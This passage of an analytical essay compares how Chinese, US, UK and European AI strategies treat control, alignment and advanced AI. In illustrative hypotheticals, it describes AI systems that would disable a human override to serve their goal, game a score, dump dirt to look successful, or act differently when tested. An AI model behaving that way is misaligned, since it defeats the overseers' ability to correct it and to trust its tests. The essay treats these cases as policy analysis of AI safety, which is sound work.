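The three adjectives in that sentence describe the *development* of AI. The State Council was asking for a process that the authorities can steer, which does not require any individual machine to obey its operator. The first adjective, *anquan*, is broader than the English "safe" because it means both safety and security. It covers a robot that doesn't injure its owner and a network that foreign spies cannot enter.

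The measures that follow fit this reading. The State Council called for:

- research on how AI affects national security and the protection of secrets;
- an early-warning system for security problems;
- supervision of both the design of AI systems and their use;
- tests and certification, with attention to a system's complexity, uncertainty and interpretability;
- stronger penalties for the abuse of data, violations of privacy and unethical conduct.

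MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, likewise connects the phrase with dangers to the economy, social stability and national security. The State Council said officials should concentrate on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. Like the US Council, it distinguished between near-term and long-term concerns, but its long-term concern was AI's effect on society rather than a machine that rewrites its own software.

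The plan might go further where it called for China to study "robot alienation" as a major problem shared by all countries, but it did not explain the term. The Chinese word for alienation, *yihua*, is also the usual translation of Marx's term for what happens when the things people make become a foreign power over them. In that sense, robot alienation would be close to loss of control. It could equally mean that people grow estranged from one another as they spend more time with machines. The phrase appears beside "safety supervision" in a sentence about international cooperation on laws and rules, which doesn't make clear which meaning was intended.

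### Did the plan mention general AI?

In a box listing basic theories, the State Council asked for mathematical models of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which is now the most common Chinese term for AGI. But *tongyong* can also mean "common" or "general-purpose". The State Council used it in that sense in the same box, in an item about computing models for swarm intelligence, and DigiChina translated the full phrase as "common AI". The models were to be "data-driven" and come last in an entry about big data, so the phrase is somewhat more likely to mean AI methods that work on many kinds of data than AGI.

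The plan also sets a goal for hybrid intelligence, in which people and machines work together, to reach levels of learning and reflection that "approach or exceed" those of humans. The same box calls for research on systems with a "human in the loop". This goal doesn't require a machine that matches a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. A doctor who makes better diagnoses with the help of software than any doctor could alone would count as a success.

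Whichever translation is right, these were research aims. The State Council gave no warning about them, whereas the US Council had at least asked in 2016 for research on keeping self-improving systems safe.

The Chinese plan, however, had stronger provisions for implementation. The State Council put an office in the Ministry of Science and Technology in charge of carrying it out, with annual plans and evaluations. It also set 2025 as the date by which China should be able to assess and control the security of AI. The US research plan had not made anyone responsible for its paragraph on long-term AI safety. This difference matters less for robot alienation, because the State Council gave that topic no deadline or budget of its own.

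### The 2019 principles and "more advanced" AI

The office in charge of the plan then set up an expert committee on governance. On 17 June 2019, after inviting suggestions online and consulting specialists, the committee published *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), eight principles for responsible AI development addressed to everyone involved in it. The preamble repeats the 2017 formula. DigiChina's translation, *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, renders the formula's first adjective as "safe/secure" to preserve both meanings.

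The committee's fifth principle concerned control of AI systems themselves. It said developers should keep making systems more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and that people should over time be able to audit and supervise them, trace what they have done, and trust them. The committee also asked for systems to be robust and resistant to interference, and for the ability to assess and manage AI safety.

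Engineers can work on these properties. If a bank's software refuses a loan, for example, an auditor should be able to find out which data it used and who approved the design. The list has much in common with the new safety passage in the US research plan's update of the same month, but neither includes a method for finding out whether a system has the right goal.

The eighth principle, on "agile governance", is mainly about finding and addressing risks promptly as the technology changes. In its last sentence, the committee called for continuing research and foresight on the potential risks of more advanced AI, so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. This is the clearest counterpart in the Chinese texts to the US paragraph on long-term safety.

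Like the US Council, the Chinese committee named no harm. Unlike the Council, it listed no lines of research and did not say how advanced the future AI would be, so a study of driverless lorries in 2030 would fit its wording as well as a study of superintelligence. The wording would also cover dangerous AI of any design, while the US Council considered only systems that rewrite their own software. The committee asked for the research to continue, which suits a subject where forecasts keep changing, but it did not say who should do or fund it.

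In the first principle, the committee wrote that AI development should conform to human values and ethics. This resembles a definition of value alignment, but the rest of the principle is about promoting the common good, protecting people's rights and preventing misuse, so the committee was using the looser, ethical sense. A developer could follow the principle faithfully and still build an AI that pursues its objective in unintended ways, like the robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its own dirt.

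### The right to switch a system off

The committee published a longer set of ethical norms on 25 September 2021, the same month that the UK government wrote its sentence on "non-aligned" AGI. The norms contain six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. According to their opening paragraph, they implement the 2017 plan and the 2019 principles. This link to earlier policy is better evidence of follow-through than anything that came of the US paragraph, though the norms concern ethics and control in general.

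The controllability requirement, as translated in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), is that people must have full power to make their own decisions. They may accept or refuse a service that uses AI, and they may withdraw from an interaction or stop an AI system at any time. The committee then stated the general rule: "Ensure that AI is always under human control."

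The Chinese committee's 2021 text gives people control over AI, including the power to stop a system, which the US paragraph of 2016 does not mention. The committee did not discuss whether a capable system might resist being switched off. It considered only whether people have the right to stop a system, which was a reasonable approach for the software of 2021. The general provisions contain nothing like the 2019 sentence on more advanced AI, and they advise against both underestimating and exaggerating ethical risks.

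CSET points out that the norms specify no means of enforcement or punishment. A customer whose bank offers only an automated adviser could cite the norms in a complaint, but would need another law to force the bank to provide a human adviser.

| | 2017 plan | 2019 principles | 2021 norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should be controllable | The development and use of AI | AI systems | AI systems, with a right for people to stop them |
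| Main means | State supervision, tests, certification | Transparency, audit, traceability, robustness | Rights to refuse, withdraw and terminate |
| Future AI | "Robot alienation", undefined | Research on the risks of "more advanced" AI | Not in the general provisions |
| Whose values or interests | Society and national security | Humanity | Humanity, the public interest, national or regional ethics |
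| Delivery | An office, evaluations and some target dates | No office or budget for the research | No stated enforcement |

Observers have disagreed about how far ahead Chinese officials were looking. Commenting on the 2021 norms in the South China Morning Post, the analyst Rebecca Arcesati said the Chinese state was thinking seriously about long-term changes "from social alienation to existential risks". The norms may well have grown out of such thinking, but neither the plan nor the principles mention human extinction.

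Other evidence suggests that people close to the government had considered AGI. CAICT's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2021, two months before the norms, recommended a cautious approach to AGI research. CAICT, a state research academy, wrote it with the research arm of the retailer JD.com. The white paper is advice and not a national strategy, but it makes it less likely that the committee omitted AGI from its general provisions simply because nobody in China had raised the subject.

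### How control differs from alignment

A controllable system follows its operators' instructions, including instructions to stop, but it can still not be aligned in the technical sense.

A city might put an AI system in charge of its water network and tell it to lose as little water as possible through leaks. Less water escapes when the pressure is low, so the system might reduce the pressure at 1 a.m., leaving taps on the upper floors dry. The system would have the wrong goal even though it was secure (nobody had hacked it), reliable (it did the same thing every night) and controllable (an engineer could restore the pressure within a minute).

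The first complaint arrives at six o'clock. By the time the engineer has acted, people have been without water for five hours and one minute. An override that worked in six seconds would have saved them 54 seconds. Most of the harm came from the delay in noticing the problem, which no improvement to the override would shorten. A system that had learned what residents want from a water supply would have kept the pressure up while everyone was asleep.

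Control can still be a reasonable substitute for alignment. No engineer can be certain that a goal is right, and the override lets the city discover and correct its mistake. For ordinary software in 2017 or 2021, companies could provide the audits and off switches a government insisted on, but nobody could have certified that a system shared human values.

The two aims become harder to separate as systems become more capable. If a water system's only goal is to reduce leaks, and it can predict that the engineer will step in, disabling the override would help it meet that goal. People can keep control of such a system only if it is corrigible, meaning that it does not resist correction. Giving people a legal right to terminate an AI system does not make it corrigible.

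In its 2017 plan, the State Council wanted AI that could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" to help maintain social stability. A system that does this for the police may be fully under human control, but not under the control of the people it watches, who might well say that it conflicts with their values. The 2021 norms allow individuals to withdraw from an interaction with AI, but it is hard to avoid being watched by a street camera.

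It is also difficult to choose whose values AI should be aligned with. The 2021 norms require people to respect shared human values, give priority to the public interest and comply with national or regional ethics. The committee did not say what to do when these conflict. The US research plan also lacked a way to resolve such conflicts.

### Germany, France and Russia

European leaders also wrote about keeping people in charge, but they often worried about a different danger. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) quotes from the German and French strategies of 2018. The German government wanted to use AI to improve security, efficiency and sustainability while promoting "freedom of action and self-determination for each and every citizen". In a separate high-technology strategy, it warned that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow".

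The French strategy consists of a report by a group led by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, a speech by President Macron, and a website. According to the website, industrial policy focuses on the early detection of disease, regions without enough doctors, and cities with zero-emission transport. In the speech, Macron said that France had a moral responsibility to prevent an "Orwellian syndrome", in which technology turns from an instrument of freedom into a form of control. He also said that the AI revolution was already under way, not 50 or 60 years away.

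The Chinese committee required in 2021 that people keep control over machines. Macron instead feared that some people would use machines to control others, which is possible only if the machines obey. A surveillance system that always obeyed its operators would therefore meet the Chinese requirement and still justify Macron's fear.

Presidential Decree No. 490 brought Russia's national strategy, which runs to 2030, into effect in 2019. Koundouri and colleagues report that a code of ethics followed in 2021, whose principles include a human-centred approach and respect for human autonomy and free will. In 2022 Russia set up a commission to check whether the companies and institutions that had signed the code were following it. The general provisions of the Chinese norms did not provide for such a body. The principle of free will, like self-determination in the German text, concerns what people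 should keep for themselves and does not specify what goals a machine should have.

### Why so few strategies discuss AGI

National AI strategies may include little about powerful AI partly because governments wrote them for another purpose. *Missing Persons* notes that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes them as setting out what AI can contribute to a country's social and economic development. Officials use them to set priorities for public investment and research. This doesn't fully explain the omission, because strategies do discuss harms that have little to do with growth, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The US research plan and the UK strategy also had economic aims, yet both included a few sentences on powerful AI.

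Officials may have left AGI out because they thought it was too far off, but the evidence suggests there was also another cause. Officials writing a plan that ends in 2030 have little reason to cover a technology they expect in 2060. In 2016, however, the US Council asked for research on long-term safety even though it believed general AI was decades away, so this belief alone does not produce silence. If it were the main cause, the silence should also have ended as forecasts became shorter. Koundouri and colleagues looked mostly at documents from 2023 to 2025 and still reported nothing on AGI, while Iluobe and Selvan found little on structural risks in African documents available in mid-2026. These later results are not conclusive, because officials can be slow to revise their beliefs.

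Present harms are a more persuasive explanation. Iluobe and Selvan observe that problems such as disinformation and violations of privacy have identifiable victims, create political pressure at home and can be addressed with laws that governments already know how to write. Politicians are often among the victims. In Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and automated social media accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions. A minister can promptly ask for a draft law to address harms like these, but it's much less clear what to ask for in response to misaligned AGI.

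Some people treat AI safety as a luxury for poorer countries, one that has to wait for electricity, schools and clinics. Iluobe and Selvan quote the Ethiopian prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as saying in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". They accept that limited resources matter, but object that many of the risks are already present, including disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses. They also argue that governments do not face a fixed choice between safety and opportunity, since large technology companies help to decide which issues look urgent.

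The first objection is right about disinformation. It is a weaker argument for having a government with few specialists study misaligned goals, which are a more distant part of the problem. The second objection is harder to test, because a government that ignores AGI under the influence of companies will publish much the same strategy as one that ignores it for lack of staff.

Most governments also had little power over how advanced AI was developed. Africa accounts for less than 0.5 per cent of the world's production of machine-learning and large language models, according to a figure that Iluobe and Selvan cite. Zambia's government can regulate how Zambian banks use AI, but not how a company in California trains its next model. This may help explain why the passages on powerful AI come from the United States, Britain and China, which all had leading researchers or companies of their own,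 though three countries are too few to prove this. Iluobe and Selvan argue that countries without such companies need international agreements all the more.

### Strategies as pictures of a national future

Scholars who study political language have another explanation, based on the purpose of a strategy. Bareis and Katzenbach call these documents a "hybrid of policy and discourse". A government uses a strategy to allocate money, make rules and describe the country that AI will help to create. Bareis and Katzenbach read 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found almost the same story in all four.

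The argument begins with the claim that AI is a historic break that nobody can prevent. The next claim is that competition makes AI a necessity, since a country that falls behind will lose its prosperity and security. The last is that the future is uncertain, so leaders are needed to seize the opportunities and limit the dangers. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the last step does not fit the first, because leaders can do little about a technology that nobody can stop or divert.

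The countries' strategies describe different futures. Germany's is industrial and ethical, with AI "made in Germany", and France's is humanist. The United States under President Trump promised free markets and stronger workers, and China promised social order. Paltieli, in *The Political Imaginary of National AI Strategies*, similarly argues that democracies' strategies help citizens picture a future in which AI has solved some of democracy's present problems. These visions have practical effects, because changing course becomes expensive once a government has spent heavily on one.

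This account could explain why misaligned AGI rarely appears in the strategies. A leader can promise to retrain workers or protect privacy, and so present those dangers as reasons for leadership. But a machine that escapes everyone's control threatens all countries alike, and no national government can credibly promise to deal with it alone. It is also awkward to argue that the fastest countries will win while admitting that the winner may lose control of the technology.

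Bareis and Katzenbach mention general AI only in passing, as an example of a myth, because its arrival always seems imminent. By "myth" they mean a story that matters because it reflects people's hopes, whether or not it is true. Their argument is therefore compatible with general AI arriving soon, but they study the stories in the strategies and don't ask whether officials assessed the danger correctly.

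Their account explains why a strategy leaves AGI out better than it explains why one includes it. The American documents in their sample date from 2018 to 2021, which excludes the 2016 research plan. That plan's paragraph on long-term safety would have fit the account poorly, because it offers no national vision and the executive summary omits it. The Chinese sentence of 2019 is similar, since it comes at the very end of the last principle, where officials who wanted to advertise their country's future would hardly have put it. Both passages read more like the work of specialists who thought someone should look into the problem.

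## The US National Security Commission on AI's 2021 report

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a US advisory commission, published its *Final Report*. The strategy combines the national vision typical of such documents with a short passage written by people who knew the alignment problem. Congress had created NSCAI in its defence act for 2019 and told it to examine competition, investment, research, ethics and the "potential risks of military use". According to the report's preface, Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission.

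The commission could only make recommendations, but it called its work "a strategy for winning the AI era" and drafted bills and executive orders so that Congress and the president could act quickly. Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021) reported a unanimous vote on 1 March, but VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* noted that two commissioners abstained on the chapters about military foundations and AI innovation.

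Three of the commissioners had played a part in the events of 2016. Jason Matheny had co-chaired the task force that wrote the research plan. Eric Horvitz had co-written the article that was almost certainly the source of the plan's item on self-monitoring. Andrew Moore had said at the White House workshop in Pittsburgh that AI systems should be tested against long lists of bad outcomes.

### From the January draft to the March report

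NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) has a paragraph on AGI, which it describes as AI that reaches beyond "narrow, vertical wedges of expertise". The commission reported a debate between people who expected AGI to come from particular breakthroughs and people who expected researchers to keep broadening AI one skill at a time. The difference matters for safety, though the commission did not make this connection in the draft, because testers can adjust to gradual progress, while a sudden leap may leave them with tests designed for a much weaker system. The commission wrote that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", and that the country "should not shy away from" working towards more human-like systems.

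The draft paragraph contains nothing about danger or alignment. The commission cited two web articles listing leading companies to support its statement that some groups were pursuing general AI. One was titled "9 Companies Doing Exceptional Work In AGI, Just Like OpenAI". The 2016 plan had cited four research papers in its footnote on safety.

By March the commission had changed its position. The final version of the chapter, NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, keeps the draft's heading, "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence", and its first sentence. But the commission now acknowledged that AGI might be dangerous, allowed for leaps in capability, and called for research on value alignment. The 2016 research plan had made a similar call more than four years earlier, though at least one reader took the commission's call for one of the first by a leading government.

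The commission's reason for adding the warning is unclear. It invited public comment on its drafts, and in October 2020 the Future of Life Institute (2020), with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, urged it to treat pandemics as a security problem and to weigh technological advantage against the dangers of arms races and accidents. The three groups may have had some influence, but Horvitz and Matheny already knew the subject well.

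The passage's position probably reduced its effect. It is in a background chapter before the 16 numbered ones, which contain the main recommendations. The commission also wrote "Blueprints for Action", which set out the steps that departments should take. NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints* lists chapter blueprints only for the numbered chapters. A congressional aide looking for a provision to copy into a bill would have had little reason to open the background chapter.

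### "Justified confidence"

Most of the commission's practical advice on safety is in the seventh chapter of its report, summarised in NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*. The phrase "justified confidence" comes from an international engineering standard, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" and requires stronger grounds as dependence on a system grows. The commission turned this into a question for officials about how much confidence in the machine is enough in a given circumstance.

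The commission said engineers should measure how often a system raises false alarms and how often it misses what it should find. They should also find out where its competence ends, which is hard because AI systems tend to be brittle near that boundary. The commission called for "aggressive stress testing" and for building systems from components that check both the data they receive and the data they pass on. Once a system is in use, engineers should monitor it for anomalies.

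This last task resembles the self-monitoring architectures of the 2016 plan but improves on them in two ways. The commission said that the system should also handle the errors its monitor detects, which the plan had omitted. It also warned that people must protect the monitor itself, though it was thinking of foreign spies and saboteurs rather than a system that rewrites its own monitor.

NSCAI considered existing testing methods inadequate for AI and asked for "an entirely new type". It also wanted more federal research on security, robustness and interpretability, and ways for staff to report irresponsible development. It recommended that every department critical to national security have a full-time senior official for responsible AI. Only the Defense Department had a dedicated official at the time.

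These measures would help with advanced AI as well as with a faulty target-recognition program. But the commission's standard is whether a system performs "as intended", and if testers judged that by the amount of dirt collected, the robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its own dirt could pass every test.

### American values as the alignment target

The commission's other main text on the subject is its "Key Considerations", a set of recommended practices that grew out of its work on ethics. It issued these in July 2020 as NSCAI's *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and later abridged them in an appendix to the final report. The practices are meant mainly for national security agencies, but the fuller edition, NSCAI's *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), describes them as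 relevant to AI systems more generally.

In the Key Considerations, the commission wanted agencies to align AI systems with American values and the rule of law, which is the looser, ethical sense of alignment. The January draft lists "individual liberty and equal protection under law" among these values. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition, Conflict Preparation* (2021), likewise describes the report's democratic model of AI in terms of privacy, civil liberties and civil rights. The commission also used "alignment" simply to mean agreement between documents, as in an annex to NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* about the "alignment" of the Key Considerations with existing ethics principles.

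Reliability and democratic values require different engineering work. Suppose an airport installs software that compares travellers' faces with a watch list, under a contract that allows it to stop one innocent traveller in a thousand by mistake. In a test with 100,000 innocent travellers, the software stops exactly 100, the most the contract allows.

| Innocent travellers | Number tested | Wrongly stopped | Error rate |
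|---|---|---|---|
| Members of a minority | 20,000 | 60 | 0.3% |
| Everyone else | 80,000 | 40 | 0.05% |
| All | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |

The software meets the contract, but a member of the minority is six times as likely as anyone else to be stopped by mistake. An engineer concerned only with reliability would next check that the software maintains the contracted rate in poor light or when somebody tries to fool the camera. An engineer concerned with equal protection has to break the errors down by group. If the only way to narrow the gap is to miss more people who are on the list, the engineer can calculate the trade-off, but a court or a legislature has to decide what is acceptable. The rule of law also requires deciding who may put a name on the list and how a traveller can appeal, and engineers can help by keeping good records.

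Neither kind of work guarantees that the software has the right goal. For example, the software might keep learning after installation and be scored by the share of its stops that officers confirm. NSCAI warned that people are prone to trust machines too much. If the officers trust the software too much, it could raise its score by choosing people who look suspicious to them, whether or not those people are on the list. Checking its stops against the list, rather than against the officers' decisions, would reveal the problem.

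The commission's texts contain three possible alignment targets. The phrase "as intended" refers to the intentions of the people who design or operate a system. The Key Considerations refer to national values. In the closing paragraph of its draft introduction, the commission said it wanted to advance science "for the benefit of all humanity", a phrase that Davis Wright Tremaine also quotes from the final report.

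In the report, national values take priority in deciding what AI systems should do. They limit what operators may intend, so an official who orders unlawful surveillance is not entitled to a system that carries it out well. Humanity benefits from American leadership but has no separate say in what the systems should do. NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director* likewise presents investment in AI "based on our values" as good for everyone. An expert interviewed for ASU News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2021) said that if the United States led, it and its allies could develop AI "in alignment with democratic values".

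That assumption is easiest to defend by comparison with the alternative the commission had in mind, China's use of AI to repress the Uyghurs. It is weaker where American interests differ from those of other people, such as foreigners whose messages a US intelligence agency lawfully reads using AI.

NSCAI also wrote in the draft that technology "does not possess an ideology" and that its design and use reflect the values of those who design and employ it. This is true of a face-recognition camera, which can serve a democracy or a dictatorship, but not of a system with a misspecified goal, whose behaviour may reflect nobody's values. The commission expected in the draft that countries would differ mainly in how they used the technology. Treating AI as a contest between political systems largely overlooks the possibility that both sides build something neither wanted.

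### Did the race with China work against safety?

NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". Inside Defense, a trade publication, observed that the commission approached most of its findings "through the lens of competition with China". Critics thought this emphasis would create danger. The Nation made this criticism in its headline, *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*. Lucy Suchman, who studies how people interact with machines, wrote about six premises that she thought the commission had not examined, and discussed the supposed arms race with Justin Hendrix in *AI and National Security*. Pascal and Hwang (2019) had already responded to the interim report in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, arguing that a mixture of competition and cooperation would serve American interests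 better.

For example, two rivals might each plan to test a new weapon for 12 months. Either could get ahead by testing for only six, but if both did so, neither would gain a lead and both would deploy a weapon with half the testing. They would be better off if both tested for the full year, but each has to trust the other to do it.

The commission mainly argued that safety helps a country compete. It reasoned that operators would not use AI that behaves unpredictably and Congress would not fund it, so a country that skipped testing would gain little. In the January draft, it quoted a basketball coach's advice to "be quick, but don't hurry". It also warned that waiting could leave American soldiers facing an adversary with better technology.

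This answer is convincing for failures that people notice. A pilot who has seen a program mistake a school bus for a tank will stop using it. The answer works less well for the failures that worry alignment researchers, where a system behaves well in tests and its bad goal becomes apparent only later. Operators will use such a system because it appears to work. Competition also affects the answer to the commission's own question of how much confidence is enough. An official who believes a rival is six months behind will be tempted to accept weaker evidence than one who believes the rival is six years behind.

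The commission also recommended regular high-level talks with China, and talks with both China and Russia about the danger that military systems acting at "machine speed" could escalate a conflict before people could intervene. It stated that AI must not authorise the launch of nuclear weapons, and in the draft it opposed cutting the technology ties with China that benefit basic research. These proposals are evidence against the accusation that it saw only a race, and they would reduce some of the dangers of one. But they concern war more than the development of AGI, where a rival could also save time by cutting tests.

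### What Congress and the agencies acted on

Congress had adopted some of the commission's earlier recommendations before the final report appeared in March 2021. NSCAI pointed to the defence act for 2021, which became law on 1 January of that year, so the final report cannot have caused it. The act directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, which NIST published in January 2023. The framework comes close to the standards, metrics and tools that NSCAI requested from NIST in the report's seventh chapter, but it is mostly guidance for organisations and does not give them a way to measure whether a system has the right goal.

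In June 2022 the Defense Department published a plan for responsible AI that included work on testing. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, a step similar to one the commission had proposed. Neither step shows that officials were following the commission, because the department had adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and many others had made the same argument about nuclear weapons.

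The recommendations on competition fared better. The commission asked for $35 billion to make computer chips in the United States, and in August 2022 Congress provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the report's influence to the export controls on advanced chips that October and to the later work of people from the commission, such as Matheny. Congress also had other reasons to support the chip industry, including shortages during the pandemic.

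Research funding did not keep pace with the commission's plan. According to ASU News, the commission wanted annual spending on AI research outside defence to rise from about $1.5 billion to $32 billion by 2026. In May 2024 the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* still called for emergency funds to close the gap, with "responsible innovation" among the priorities.

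None of these measures was specifically for research on long-term alignment. The closest federal programme, the National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, offered about $20 million in 2023. The commission wanted the government to spend about 1,600 times that amount on non-defence AI research in 2026 alone.

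## The UK's 2021 National AI Strategy and "non-aligned" AGI

Six months after the American commission reported, the British government included a warning about AGI in its *National AI Strategy* (2021), a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". The strategy's three "pillars" are investment in research and skills, the spread of AI through the economy, and governance. The governance pillar ends with four paragraphs headed "AI risk, safety, and long-term development". In the first, the government stated that it takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the "unforeseeable changes" this would mean for Britain and the world.

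### One sentence on AGI, then deepfakes

The government wrote only that one sentence about AGI. The next sentence covers dangers that need attention "here and now": deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video), misinformation from authoritarian regimes, and attacks on consumers or critical infrastructure.

The rest of the paragraph helps to explain the opening sentence. The government wanted to protect the country from both "bad actors using AI" and "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". The first risk comes from people whose software does what they want, such as a fraudster who imitates a customer's voice to empty her bank account. The second includes systems with the wrong goal, which are dangerous even if everyone involved means well. Non-aligned AGI fits the second description, so the government was most likely using "aligned" in its technical sense.

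The UK strategy did not tie the danger of non-aligned AGI to a particular design, whereas the US Council's 2016 paragraph covers only software that rewrites itself. Elsewhere the British government wrote of "more general AI", which presumably means systems that handle a wider range of tasks without matching people at all of them. This looser phrase is useful because officials can start work before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived.

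The strategy discusses AGI more fully on page 17, under the heading "The longer term". The UK Government noted there that AI has gone through cycles of hype since the 1950s, with its promises always "about 20 years away", and that AGI may seem "like a science fiction concept", but said that concern about safety is "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". Although its "first focus" was on the economic and social effects of existing systems, the government took "the firm stance" that Britain must watch how the technology develops, take the possibility of AGI seriously, and "actively direct the technology in a peaceful, human-aligned direction".

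The government did not explain how it would direct the technology, which is a much bigger undertaking than taking a risk seriously. It also wrote that AI could change the world "long before any system 'wakes up'". The quotation marks around "wakes up" suggest a joke, but the phrase repeats the idea of a machine waking up, which Nate Soares of MIRI had tried to correct in 2016.

The government described the harm vaguely, writing of "unforeseeable changes" on page 60, "extreme risks" on page 18 and "catastrophic risks" in its list of actions. In these passages the word "existential" appears only in the title of an article in a footnote. Calling the changes unforeseeable is in some tension with promising to anticipate catastrophes, but the two are compatible if officials can recognise that a dangerous capability is close without knowing what would follow.

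### Aligned with what, and who decides?

The strategy gives a working definition of AI (machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence) but does not define AGI or "non-aligned". On page 17, the government expresses concern about "non-human-aligned systems", which suggests that the alignment target is humanity. That phrase is also ambiguous, and *UK's new 10-year National AI Strategy, released today*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces it as "nonhuman-aligned", which would describe systems that serve something other than people.

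Other pages of the strategy suggest that AI should align with national values. Just before the passage on AGI, the UK Government wrote that the Ministry of Defence was working to ensure "clear alignment with the values and norms of the society we represent". "Alignment" here has its looser, ethical sense, and the society is British. The strategy's ten-year vision likewise includes international standards "that reflect our values".

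Whom an AGI is supposed to be aligned with would affect who deals with a problem. Suppose a trading firm builds an AGI that does what its owners intend and makes them rich by emptying other people's pension funds. In the technical sense, the system is aligned because it follows its owners' intentions, so the matter belongs to the police and the financial regulator. If "aligned" means serving people in general, the same system is non-aligned and falls within the subject that the government gave to its Office for AI.

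The government did not say who would judge whether a system is aligned, either. A company might run 10,000 tests on a new system, see no harmful behaviour and declare it aligned. If the system would do harm in one situation out of every 50,000, and the company picks its test situations at random, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − 1/50,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.82

so the company would miss the fault about four times in five. The result is worth even less if the system can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Officials who want more than the company's word need staff able to decide what to test and how often. In June 2021, Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021), in *Future Proof*, a report on extreme risks from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, described technical expertise in AI across the government as "sorely lacking". Without it, the developer would be the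 judge.

### What the government promised

The government's claim to take the risk of non-aligned AGI seriously describes an attitude, which cannot be verified directly. One way to test it is to look at how the government treated other dangers it said it took seriously. It ranked those dangers in a classified National Security Risk Assessment and a public National Risk Register, and departments planned accordingly.

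These tools were badly suited to AGI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* quotes a parliamentary committee's complaint that the assessment neglected risks unlikely to occur within two years. Ord and colleagues cited a survey in which the median expert expected human-level AI by 2040. An assessment with a two-year horizon would not cover a danger expected in 2040 until 2038. Ord and colleagues also pointed out that the last register before the Covid-19 pandemic had estimated up to 100 deaths from a new infectious disease, so even listed dangers could be badly underestimated.

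The government attached several promises to its statement about AGI. Some reappear in a numbered list of ten governance actions, and a summary at the front of the strategy gives timeframes for many of them.

| Promise | Owner | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate the assessment of long-term safety and risks (action 9) | Office for AI | None, but "horizon scanning" to begin within 6 months |
| Monitor AI progress more precisely and promptly | "The government" | None |
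| Use the National Security and Investment Act against "potentially concerning actors" | "The government" | 12 months and beyond |
| Review the approach to emerging technologies | A forthcoming National Resilience Strategy | None |
| Explain how defence will develop and use AI (action 6) | Ministry of Defence | Within 3 months |
| Support safety through research on AI theory | National AI Research and Innovation Programme | Launch in 12 months or later |
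| Consider narrow and more general AI as a "top-level security issue" | "Central government", with the security agencies | None |
| Understand how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks (action 10) | None | 12 months and beyond |

The section gives no funding figure for any of these promises. The Office for AI was responsible for delivering the strategy as a whole, so any promise not assigned to a specific body fell to it by default. But the Office was a small policy unit and could not give orders to the security agencies.

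Action 9 reads: "Coordinate cross-government processes to accurately assess long term AI safety and risks". The UK Government said this would include evaluating research infrastructure and the technical expertise in government. Officials would learn from these evaluations whether they had the people and computers to assess a risk, and the assessment itself would come later. The closest task with a deadline is in the summary, where the government promised to establish "medium and long term horizon scanning functions" within six months. Horizon scanning means looking systematically for early signs of change. Outsiders could at least check in March 2022 whether these functions existed.

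The government called a better approach to monitoring "critical" and wrote that it "will work to" adopt one, but it did not say what it would measure. A count of AI companies, a record of computing power used in training and a test of whether models can deceive people all measure progress, but only the last would provide much evidence about alignment.

The National Security and Investment Act lets ministers examine and block takeovers and investments on security grounds. They could use it to stop a hostile state from buying a British AI laboratory. The Act does not address misalignment, because it does not regulate the goals of a system that a friendly owner builds. It also came seven years after the most important British case, Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind.

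The government worded the last promise in two ways. In the list of actions, officials were to learn, with help from researchers and from the defence and security agencies, how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". In the summary, the same groups were to find out what public sector actions can "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". Mitigation is a weaker aim than prevention, since it may only mean reducing the damage from a catastrophe. The summary also adds the aim of advancing AI, which could conflict with prevention if the safest course were to delay a system. The difference may only be careless editing, but a department that wanted to do less could cite the weaker version. Both versions commit officials to understanding the problem but don't specify what they would do afterwards.

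In these passages, the British government gave a named office the job of assessing long-term risk but did not list any research on alignment, whereas the US Council listed four lines of research in 2016 but gave nobody the job of pursuing them.

### Where the wording came from

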